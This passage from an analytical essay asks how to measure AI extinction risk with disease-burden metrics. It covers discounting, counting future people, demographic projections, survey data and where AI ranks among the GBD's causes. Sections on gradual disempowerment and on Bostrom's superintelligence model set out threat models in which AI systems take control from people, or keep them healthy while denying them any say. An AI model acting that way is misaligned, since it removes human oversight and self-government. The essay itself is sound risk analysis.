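The last factor is the chance that extinction has not happened earlier. At a risk of 10% per century, that chance is still about 0.93 after 74 years. If the analyst then discounts the result by a further 1% a year for catastrophic risk, the expected deaths in that year fall to 0.48 of their value. The calculation then gives the deaths less weight because of the same danger that is expected to cause them.

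The 1% is also far too high to be an extinction forecast, since a risk of 1% a year would add up to 63% over a century. The Treasury does not intend it as one. Its allowance covers disruption from events such as natural disasters, and includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. Freeman and Groom criticise the current guidance for mixing existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete. The guidance does not specify how much each contributes to the 1%, so an analyst cannot subtract just the part for extinction.

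Removing the whole 1% and modelling survival directly is cleaner. For a programme that reduces the risk from AI, the analyst needs only the background risk, which is the chance that something other than AI ends humanity first. If that were 1% per century, lives saved 74 years from now would keep a weight of 0.993. The analyst can then choose whether to add a rate for impatience, and show its effect separately. The AI risk itself belongs in the burden, because a fixed discount rate would not change when the programme reduced that risk.

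Freeman and Groom would keep a 1% addition to the discount rate for ordinary projects, but only as a premium for benefits that are greatest when the economy is doing well. For protection against disasters, they would instead subtract 0.5%, because help is worth most when people are poorest. This reasoning suits vaccines or food stocks that help survivors through a catastrophe. It is less convincing for a programme that prevents extinction, since the people it saves would live in a society that had not become poor.

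## Deciding whether to count people not yet born

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later births, but a DALY count covers only the deaths. Years of life lost are calculated from age at death, which a person who is never born does not have. If everyone died tomorrow, the count would be 8.2 billion people times 50 years, or about 400 billion life-years. An event that left everyone healthy but unable to have children would also end humanity but add no years of life lost.

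*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a lower count, 247 billion life-years, for people now alive. It multiplies 7.6 billion people by 32.5 years, the life expectancy at birth minus the average age. This subtraction understates the years people have left, so the higher figure is better.

To include people not yet born, an analyst has to add a second quantity, the life-years they would have lived if humanity had continued. This quantity measures the size of the future rather than a loss of health, and using it requires an ethical judgement that GBD researchers never have to make.

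### The figure of 10^16 life-years

One of the first numerical estimates came from Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. It assumes that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for another 1.6 million years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, adopt the same assumptions and give some support for them. *Homo erectus*, a close relative of modern humans, lasted more than 1.6 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts one to two million. The product is:

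10 billion people × 1.6 million years = 1.6 × 10^16 life-years

Later work often rounds this to 10^16, which is about 25,000 times the count for people now living.

Matheny applied the figure to a system for detecting and deflecting asteroids. The chance of an impact large enough to cause extinction is about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century. A system that halved the risk for a century would save 0.0000005 × 1.6 × 10^16, or 8 billion, expected life-years. At a cost of $20 billion, that is $2.50 per life-year. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the cost as $1 billion, but the cost per life-year would then be about 12 cents.) If the analyst counted only the 4 × 10^11 life-years of people now alive, the same system would cost about $100,000 per life-year.

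The low price also depends on leaving future life-years undiscounted, as Matheny does and as *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) does in its main model. Discounted at 3% a year, a population of 10 billion living on Earth forever would add up to about 330 billion life-years (10 billion / 0.03), which is less than the undiscounted count for people alive today.

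The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses the figure 10^16, but for lives rather than life-years. He assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living for 100 years (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). Other estimates are far larger. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, expects about 10^30 lives, most of them digital and many in other star systems.

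Counting future people does not always change the answer much. Newberry (2021) revisits the asteroid case in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, using the $600 million that governments have spent on tracking.

| | Impact that kills a quarter of humanity | Impact that might cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per century | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Expected lives lost if it happens | 1.9 billion | 1% of 10^14 future lives |
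| Chance that early detection prevents the loss | 5% | 5% |
| Cost per life saved | $31,600 | $18,000 |

The two costs are similar because the larger asteroids are so rare and Newberry gives them only a 1% chance of causing extinction. The 5% is a placeholder. If humanity could fill the Solar System, the cost in the last column would fall from $18,000 per life to $1 for every 500 million lives, and the estimate would depend more on the assumption about space settlement than on anything known about asteroids.

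### Whose lives count

The case for counting everyone equally starts from the idea that when a person is born matters no more than where. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that most detailed philosophical work on the subject reaches this conclusion.

Equal treatment of future people is not enough alone to justify the 10^16 figure. Extinction would not make future people worse off, because there would be no future people. The analyst can count their absence as a loss only by also holding that an additional good life makes the world better. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, call this view generalised totalism, on which each good life adds the same amount of value whenever it occurs.

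Totalism has consequences that many people reject. It implies that having more happy children is a moral gain even if nobody wants them. It also implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people, an implication that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Under totalism, extinction is a loss only if future lives would be good on balance.

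On a person-affecting view, only present people count, or only those who will exist whatever we decide, because a loss needs somebody to suffer it. For example, a couple who choose not to have children do not seem to wrong the children they might have had. Extinction is still a disaster on this view, but its size is close to the DALY count.

The person-affecting view also has problems. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. If a government's neglect ruined life in 2200, the people living then might owe their existence to that neglect, and on a strict person-affecting view it would have made none of them worse off. Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, so possible people seem to matter in at least some cases.

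A compromise is to give future people less weight. Thorstad mentions arguments for discounting their wellbeing and for putting urgent duties to people alive today first, such as repairing past injustices. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and a government may similarly owe more to its present citizens. But even if each future life-year counted for a thousandth of a present one, 10^16 future life-years would count as 10^13, still about 25 times the count for people now living. An analyst who instead gave totalism a 1% chance of being right, and multiplied the 10^16 by that chance, would get about 250 times the present count.

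### The demographic objection

The 10^16 figure assumes that people will keep having enough children to maintain a population of 10 billion. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that they will not if current trends continue. A population needs about 2.05 births per woman to replace itself, and two-thirds of people already live in countries below that level.

Geruso and Spears take the United Nations' central population projection to 2100, then assume every country moves to the same low fertility rate. They follow each generation as it ages, has children and dies. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and the table shows how much of human history would remain.

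| Long-run births per woman | Where the rate is similar today | Share of all human births still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% |

The exact fertility rate makes little difference, because any rate well below two leaves only about 20 to 30 billion future births. At the American rate, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. If those 20 to 30 billion people each lived for 80 years, their lives would total 1.6 to 2.4 trillion life-years. That is four to six times the count for people now living, instead of 25,000 times.

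Geruso and Spears worry that a much smaller population could be easier to wipe out and might not sustain a complex economy, though they do not expect low fertility alone to cause extinction. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and they note that no country with very low fertility has yet returned to replacement and stayed there.

The remaining 10% matters a great deal in an expected-value calculation. A 10% chance of 10^16 future life-years gives an expected number of 10^15, or about 2,500 times the present count. But 10% is probably too high, because a rise in fertility before 2300 would not guarantee a stable population for a million years. With a 1% chance, the expected number would be about 250 times the present count. The demographic objection therefore lowers the estimate a good deal without making future people negligible,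 and it makes the result depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

### Is extinction in a class of its own?

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, the difference between peace and the first war is much greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years.

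Alexandrie and Eden accept totalism for the sake of argument but question the assumption that the population would recover. They imagine governments that care only about people now alive and divide their money well, so that an extra dollar does equal good against every risk. A philanthropist who cares about all generations can then compare risks using what they call the long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

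For extinction, both shares are 100% and the ratio is 1. Suppose another catastrophe killed half of humanity, and the population took 1,000 years of a million-year future to return to normal. Even if it stayed at half its normal size for those 1,000 years, the long-run loss would be only 0.05% and the ratio would be 0.001. If the population never caught up, the long-run loss would be 50% and the ratio would be 1, as for extinction. Whether it catches up depends on how people decide to have children.

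| Model | What determines family size | Does the population recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Ideas about the right number of children | Probably not |
| Barro–Becker | Income, wages and the cost of raising children | Not necessarily |
| Malthusian | The supply of natural resources | Yes |

In the Barro–Becker model, a disaster that kills workers but spares land and machines makes the survivors richer. They can afford more children, but higher wages also mean they lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the final drop in population can be proportionally larger than the original one. If a war destroyed people and capital in equal proportion, the survivors would have the same resources per head as before, so they would have no economic reason to change their family size and the loss would be permanent.

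The Malthusian model supports Parfit's assumption about recovery, but it also implies that permanently adding to the supply of natural resources would permanently raise the number of people. Funders who want to increase the future population might therefore have a better use for their money than preventing extinction.

The main weakness of the argument is the length of time involved. After a catastrophe that halved the population, an annual growth rate just 0.01 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been would close the gap in about 7,000 years, less than 1% of a million-year future. For the loss to be permanent, population size would have to have no effect on family size for far longer than any economic model has been tested. Alexandrie and Eden urge caution about their own cost-effectiveness estimates.

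Governments also probably do not divide their money as well as the model assumes. If they spend too little on extinction risks even when only people now alive are counted, an extra dollar there could do an unusually large amount of good. Many programmes reduce several risks at once. Better disease surveillance may help against both ordinary pandemics and the very worst ones, so a funder often does not have to choose between them.

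Alexandrie and Eden show that equal concern for future people is not enough to justify prioritizing extinction prevention. A funder also needs a view about whether humanity would recover from smaller catastrophes.

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on members of the public. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was worse, the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100%. Choosing the second step meant that they saw extinction as uniquely bad.

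Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have an extremely long and happy future.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
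| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of participants with the expected ranking who judged extinction uniquely bad*

The first row suggests that people think mainly of the immediate victims. The results for zebras and sterility support that explanation, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant. Seventy-one people were recruited for their commitment to reducing existential risk. Of those who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad.

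The last two rows are harder to interpret. Participants given the reminder read that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe, and those given the version with a happy future read that it would. Both wordings therefore included the assumption that Alexandrie and Eden dispute. The results show that many people care about the long-term future when someone describes it to them, but not how they would judge a catastrophe if recovery were uncertain.

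In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. So the public does not clearly accept the main premise of totalism.

More recent surveys show that people worry about extinction but don't consider it the top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The median American put its probability at 5%, but said the probability would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. In another American sample, preventing extinction ranked sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty,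 education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some participants to consider a threat to a city of one million before a threat to everyone. This lowered the median probability needed to make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but participants still gave extinction the same priority relative to other issues. A 10- to 15-minute lesson on expected value did not change their priorities either.

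Opinion surveys are relevant to public spending, although they cannot show which ethical view is correct. A government that put 10^16 life-years into its budget calculations would be relying on a value judgement that many of its citizens may not share.

### Reporting two separate lines

The safest approach is to report present and future life-years separately, as the table does for the earlier example of a 1% extinction risk per century.

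| People counted | Assumption about the future | Expected life-years lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alive now | None needed | 41 million |
| Not yet born | 20 to 30 billion more births | 160 to 240 million |
| Not yet born | 10 billion people for a million years | 1 trillion |

Readers can compare the first line with the burdens of malaria and heart disease. The last line is about 360 times the world's disease burden in 2023, so adding it to the first would hide everything the DALY count measures. Readers who reject totalism can ignore the lines that count future people, and those who accept it can choose the population forecast they find most plausible.

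Separate lines also prevent an unfair comparison, because disease programmes change the future population too but analysts rarely give them credit for it. A child saved from malaria may grow up and have children. If fertility stayed at 1.66 births per woman, each generation would be about 81% as large as the one before, and the child would have about four descendants in total. At replacement fertility, which the 10^16 figure implies, the child would add about one person per generation, or some 33,000 people over a million years. The assumption that multiplies the burden of extinction by 25,000 would therefore multiply the burden of a child's death by a similar factor.

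These numbers are upper estimates, because parents who lose a child sometimes have another, and in the Malthusian model the extra people would not raise the population permanently. But health programmes have other long-term benefits. Thorstad notes that the programmes contribute to economic development, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie think much ordinary health spending also reduces the risk of extinction.

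Counting descendants would also change how diseases rank. The measured burden of neonatal disorders and malaria would rise a great deal, while that of heart disease would rise much less because most of its victims are past the age of having children. An analyst who counts people not yet born for extinction should therefore count them for every other cause, using the same population forecast, or leave them out of the ranking.

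## AI outcomes that deaths and DALYs leave out

Even when a burden estimate covers only people now alive, researchers must decide which harms to count. DALYs miss most of the harm from a lasting tyranny and from several other AI outcomes that worry people, and leaving out these non-lethal harms makes AI look less dangerous than it is. Burden tables also leave out deaths that AI might prevent, which can make its overall effect look worse than it is.

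### What each outcome adds to the count

| Outcome | Effects that add DALYs | Effects that add none |
|---|---|---|
| People permanently lose control to AI, but nobody dies | None | Loss of any say over the future |
| People gradually lose influence over institutions | Hunger and illness, if necessities become unaffordable | Loss of bargaining power and of votes that matter |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Killings, injuries and mental illness | Censorship, surveillance and fear short of illness |
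| A collapse that leaves the survivors poor | Deaths in the collapse and higher death rates afterwards | Lost income, schooling and knowledge |
| Suffering or loss among AI systems, if they have interests | None | All of it |

DALYs work best for the collapse. If it left 4 billion survivors and poverty doubled their death rate from the present 0.73% a year, about 29 million more people would die each year. At 30 years of life lost per death, that is about 880 million DALYs a year for as long as the poverty lasted. The analyst should use the GBD's standard life table, because using the survivors' own life expectancy would make the measured loss shrink as conditions worsened.

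An authoritarian government adds DALYs when it kills people, injures them, or drives them into depression. But if it also runs good hospitals and prevents crime, the country's disease burden could fall while its people lose their freedom.

The GBD covers only human beings, so suffering among AI systems would add nothing to its totals. Whether any AI system has interests is an open question, but even if some were known to, analysts would still need a way to measure their suffering. AI systems have no standard life expectancy. A company can run thousands of copies of one system, and it is unclear whether they would count as one subject or as thousands.

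### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe in detail a catastrophe that need not begin with any deaths. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

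AI could gradually remove the dependence of companies, governments and cultures on people. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that let faster and cheaper AI systems decide. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If they shrank, people would spend less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. If AI also ran the police and army, the government would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have had a natural limit because communities that followed them too far tended to fail, but AI systems could go on spreading them whatever happened to their believers.

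Each of these losses would make the others harder to prevent. Companies could use their growing profits to lobby against limits on AI. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from AI displacing workers to people who cannot afford to survive.

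DALYs would give a very late warning of all this. The DALY burden could fall throughout the relative stage as medicine improved, and rise only once people began to go hungry, when they might no longer have the power to change course. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other quantities, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that people create.

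Some of Kulveit and colleagues' historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and can ignore their citizens. Norway is one exception. It has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a strong democracy, though it was one before it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks fairly safe for now, since forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. How institutions would respond is much less certain. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms, but calculating an expected burden would also require a probability that laws and voters fail to stop them.

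### Why disability weights do not stretch

Analysts cannot include these outcomes by giving each one a disability weight, because of how researchers produce the weights.

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed about 30,000 people for the 2010 round of the GBD. Respondents heard descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and said which one was healthier. The more the respondents agreed, the further apart the two conditions were in severity. These answers didn't show how the conditions compared with death, so to fix the scale from 0 to 1, the researchers asked some participants to compare programmes that saved lives with programmes that prevented illness. Acute schizophrenia received the highest weight, 0.76.

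Asking which of two people is healthier gives no useful answer about liberty, because a person can be denied the vote and remain fully healthy. Salomon and colleagues deliberately measured loss of health rather than loss of welfare, and they suggest that judgements about health vary less between cultures. The results from each survey did match the combined results closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more everywhere except Bangladesh (0.75). There is no reason to expect the same agreement about the value of political freedom. Turner and colleagues report that, even within health, critics say the narrow definition undervalues blindness, which can transform a person's life without making them ill.

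The scale also stops at 1, the equivalent of death, so a year of constant torture can count for no more than a year lost to death, even if the victim would rather have died. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a related unit, allow negative values for states worse than death, but they too measure only health-related quality of life.

A further problem is that multiplying a loss per person by the number of people doesn't capture the loss of political power, because people hold it jointly. An election goes on much as before if one citizen loses the vote, but it can't take place if everyone does.

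Suppose an analyst ignores all this and gives a weight of 0.1 to life after humanity has lost control to AI:

0.1 × 8.2 billion people × 50 years = 41 billion DALYs

This equals the life-years lost in the earlier example of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Few people have a considered view on whether those two outcomes are equally bad, and the GBD surveys did not cover the question. The European weights in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* are 0.073 for mild diarrhoea and 0.149 for moderate diarrhoea, so a weight of 0.1 would place the loss of human control between the two.

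The invented weight would then decide the ranking. The table assumes a 10% chance of this outcome per century, or 0.105% a year.

| Invented weight | Expected DALYs a year | Comparison with burdens in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.3 million | A twelfth of malaria |
| 0.1 | 43 million | Slightly below malaria |
| 0.5 | 216 million | Above ischaemic heart disease |

Nothing in the survey data favours one of these rows over another.

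### Deaths that AI might prevent

Burden tables measure harm without subtracting benefits. The row for road injuries covers traffic deaths and injuries, without subtracting the lives that ambulances saved. An AI row built the same way would leave out any lives that AI saved through better medicine.

There could be many of those lives. A 1% chance of extinction carries an expected burden of about 4.1 billion DALYs. An AI that ended all disease and injury would prevent 2.80 billion DALYs a year, offsetting that burden in about 18 months.

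Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this kind of comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The paper counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Failure would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, building superintelligence now raises life expectancy compared with never building it when:

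(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If the analyst kept the 1,400 years but discounted future life-years at 3%, it would be 44%.

Waiting is also an option, since safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. But people go on dying while they wait, at a rate of about 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model. Write p₀ for the risk today, r for the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is:

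t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is below zero, the best choice is to launch at once. Rearranging the formula shows that waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), however high it was at the start.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
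| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come only when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if progress is slow and is soon over if progress is fast.

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after success, and people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. These change the delays but leave most of them fairly short. In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best timing also differs between people, because those who are old, ill or poor have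 less to lose and less time to wait than those who are young and comfortable.

The paper does not endorse any policy and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into secret military programmes.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

*full speed ahead*, a critique of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to the paper's exclusive focus on people alive today and notes that in some cases the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk of doom. In the comments on the paper's online version, one reader complained that it compares superintelligence to life-saving surgery without making clear how much depends on that focus. The reply was that the focus is in the title, and that governments usually take an even narrower view. Bostrom states the assumption openly, but anyone who gives much weight to future generations should accept far less risk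 than his models allow.

The comparison with surgery is weak even for people alive today, because a patient chooses to risk their own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom also notes that x could stand for the share of people who die. In that case, killing 96% of humanity so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, though almost nobody would accept it, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years.

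The main models also leave out medical progress without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting up to 50 years, but does not estimate how likely one is.

Life-years, like DALYs, don't measure who is in control. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might not kill everyone, so on the model's assumptions the tolerable chance of creating one could be as high as 100%. If an AI kept people healthy for centuries but gave them no say in anything, that would count as a success in the model unless the analyst lowered the quality weight for such a life, and analysts have no agreed way to choose that weight.

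### When to subtract the benefits

Governments deciding whether or when to allow superintelligence should subtract its benefits from its harms, because they can't get the benefits without accepting the risk.

Subtracting the deaths AI prevents from the deaths it causes can mislead a funder of safety research. Suppose analysts expect AI to prevent 5 million deaths a year and cause 2 million. AI would then save a net 3 million lives a year, so it would drop out of the burden table and safety research would seem to need no money. Yet a research programme that cut the expected deaths from AI by a tenth would prevent 200,000 deaths a year in expectation. AI would prevent the same 5 million deaths with or without the programme, so they don't affect the difference between the two cases. The standard calculation of DALYs averted also subtracts the burden with a programme from the burden without it.

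The benefits do matter if the programme changes them. If research delayed AI by a year, the 5 million people AI would have saved that year would die. Research that prevented a catastrophe would also preserve the benefits that come afterwards. If superintelligence is coming anyway, on Bostrom's figures cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average person's expected life (1% of 1,400). If success did not lengthen lives, the gain would be only 0.4 years. The large benefits that might justify building superintelligence are therefore also a reason to spend heavily on making it safe.

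### Other units

A wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, usually means one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It can include fear or humiliation that never develops into illness. But people adapt to their circumstances. Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, gives the example of people with paraplegia, many of whom live excellent lives despite a serious disability. People might adapt to a stable tyranny too. Kulveit and colleagues imagine disempowered people with plentiful entertainment and pleasant drugs, and such people might well report high satisfaction.

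Hausman adds that many people see freedom and opportunity as public aims in their own right, so a measure of wellbeing would miss part of the loss even if everyone answered accurately. Wellbeing is harder to forecast than health because it also depends on economic growth, technology and politics. Capability measures, which rate people's freedom to do and be what they value, come closer to measuring what an AI takeover would destroy, but someone has to choose which freedoms to include and how much each one counts.

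Willingness to pay, the basis of the value of a statistical life, expresses every outcome in money, so a funder can compare outcomes directly with costs. But nobody buys protection against the end of self-government, so economists would have to ask hypothetical questions about small probabilities, which many people handle badly. As when this method is used to value deaths, losses to rich people would count for more than losses to poor people. People not yet born could not offer any money, and neither could AI systems, if they have interests.

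Listing outcomes that have no DALY weight beside the DALY figure avoids inventing weights for them. Each entry could give the outcome, its estimated probability and the evidence for it. However, AI would no longer have a single rank, and hurried readers may assume that an outcome without a DALY figure adds no burden.

Multi-criteria scoring restores a single ranking. A panel scores each cause on several criteria, then adds up the scores using agreed weights. Suppose heart disease scores 9 out of 10 for loss of health and 0 for loss of liberty, while AI scores 4 and 10. If liberty has 20% of the weight, heart disease leads by 7.2 to 5.2. If it has 50%, AI leads by 7.0 to 4.5. AI leads whenever liberty has more than a third of the weight. Choosing the weights is as much a value judgement as choosing the disability weight of 0.1, although the panel has to do it openly. A score of 8 also need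 not mean twice as many deaths as a score of 4, so a funder cannot use the scores to work out a cost per life saved.

For a research budget, a list of these outcomes seems the best supplement to the DALY figure. The health estimate stays comparable with those for malaria and heart disease, and the people accountable for the budget decide how much to value liberty. If they want a full ranking, they can score the listed outcomes and publish the weight at which the order changes.

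## Where AI risk falls in a burden-ranked list

The DALY part of an AI estimate can now be compared with the GBD's causes. The table below counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, applies no discount, assumes 50 years of life lost per death and spreads each risk evenly over its period.

| Forecast for AI | Expected deaths a year | DALYs a year | Rank by DALYs | Nearest causes in 2023 (million DALYs) |
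|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.40 million | 20 million | 27th to 39th | Interpersonal violence (30.2), meningitis (17.5) |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.56 million | 28 million | 27th to 39th | Interpersonal violence (30.2), meningitis (17.5) |
| 2026 panel, equal chances | 1.7 million | 86 million | 6th | Diabetes (90.2), road injuries (75.3) |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 2.9 million | 146 million | 4th | Stroke (157), lower respiratory infections (98.7) |
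| Extinction, 3% by 2100 | 3.2 million | 160 million | 3rd | Neonatal disorders (170), stroke (157) |
| Extinction, 10% over a century | 8.6 million | 430 million | 1st | Ischaemic heart disease (193) |
| Extinction, 10% over ten years | 86 million | 4.3 billion | Above all causes combined | All causes (2,800) |

AI therefore ranks anywhere from well below HIV/AIDS, which is 20th with 45.1 million DALYs, to above all diseases and injuries combined. The lowest row gives about half as many deaths as HIV/AIDS (833,000) and far fewer than tuberculosis (1.01 million). The 3% row gives more than the 2.50 million deaths from lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia.

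The 0.38% and the 3% are the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the AI experts, respectively, in the 2022 tournament. The panel rows use the newest expert forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026. These forecasts cover any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the table again uses an assumed average toll of a quarter of humanity. The "equal chances" row treats slow and rapid progress as equally likely.

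The 10% over a century is a round number, though it matches Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from AI. The 10% over ten years is close to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a BBC report that he sees a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. The word "could" makes the estimate vaguer than a forecast that AI will kill everyone.

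Some estimates are higher still but do not fit in the table. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a period. That would mean 57 million expected deaths a year if the period were a century, and about 550 million a year if it were ten years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An analyst would have to estimate how likely that condition is before using the figure.

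A rank also depends on how finely the GBD divides its causes. Lung cancer, for example, has its own row and ranks 16th, but all cancers together would rank much higher. At the broadest level, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* has only three groups. The smallest, injuries, accounted for 316 million DALYs in 2023, which is less than the expected annual burden of a 10% risk of extinction over a century.

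### Working backwards from a rank

Since the forecasts differ so much, it can help to ask what chance of extinction would give AI the same burden as a familiar cause. The first column of percentages covers the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

| To equal the DALYs from | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3.4% | 0.47% |
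| All causes combined | 40% | 6.6% |

Funders who put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 1% and 3% can rank AI above HIV/AIDS and below heart disease without choosing an exact number. For those who expect the danger within ten years, a 0.5% chance is enough to rank AI first. These thresholds count only extinction, so including smaller catastrophes would lower them.

### Which choices decide the rank

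The next table starts from the AI experts' 3% by 2100 and changes one choice at a time.

| Change | Effect on AI's burden | DALYs a year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 160 million | 3rd |
| Superforecasters' median instead of AI experts' | Divided by 8 | 20 million | 27th to 39th |
| Mean forecast instead of median | Multiplied by 3.4 | 550 million | 1st |
| Same 3% risk, but within ten years | Multiplied by 7.8 | 1.25 billion | 1st |
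| A quarter of humanity dies instead of everyone | Divided by 4 | 40 million | 23rd |
| 56 years lost per death instead of 50 | Multiplied by 1.12 | 179 million | 2nd |
| Every row discounted at 3% | Multiplied by 0.52 | 83 million | About 3rd |
| 20 to 30 billion future births added to AI alone | Multiplied by 5 to 7 | 0.8 to 1.1 billion | 1st |
| 10^16 future life-years added to AI alone | Multiplied by about 25,000 | 4 trillion | 1st |

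Counting future people has by far the largest effect, but only because the last two rows count them for AI alone. Among choices about people now alive, the source of the probability and the time period matter most.

The choice between mean and median matters only when forecasters disagree. The factor of 3.4 comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so applying it to the tournament experts' 3% assumes that they were just as divided. For the language models that Kauk questioned, the choice makes almost no difference, because their answers were close together, with a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%.

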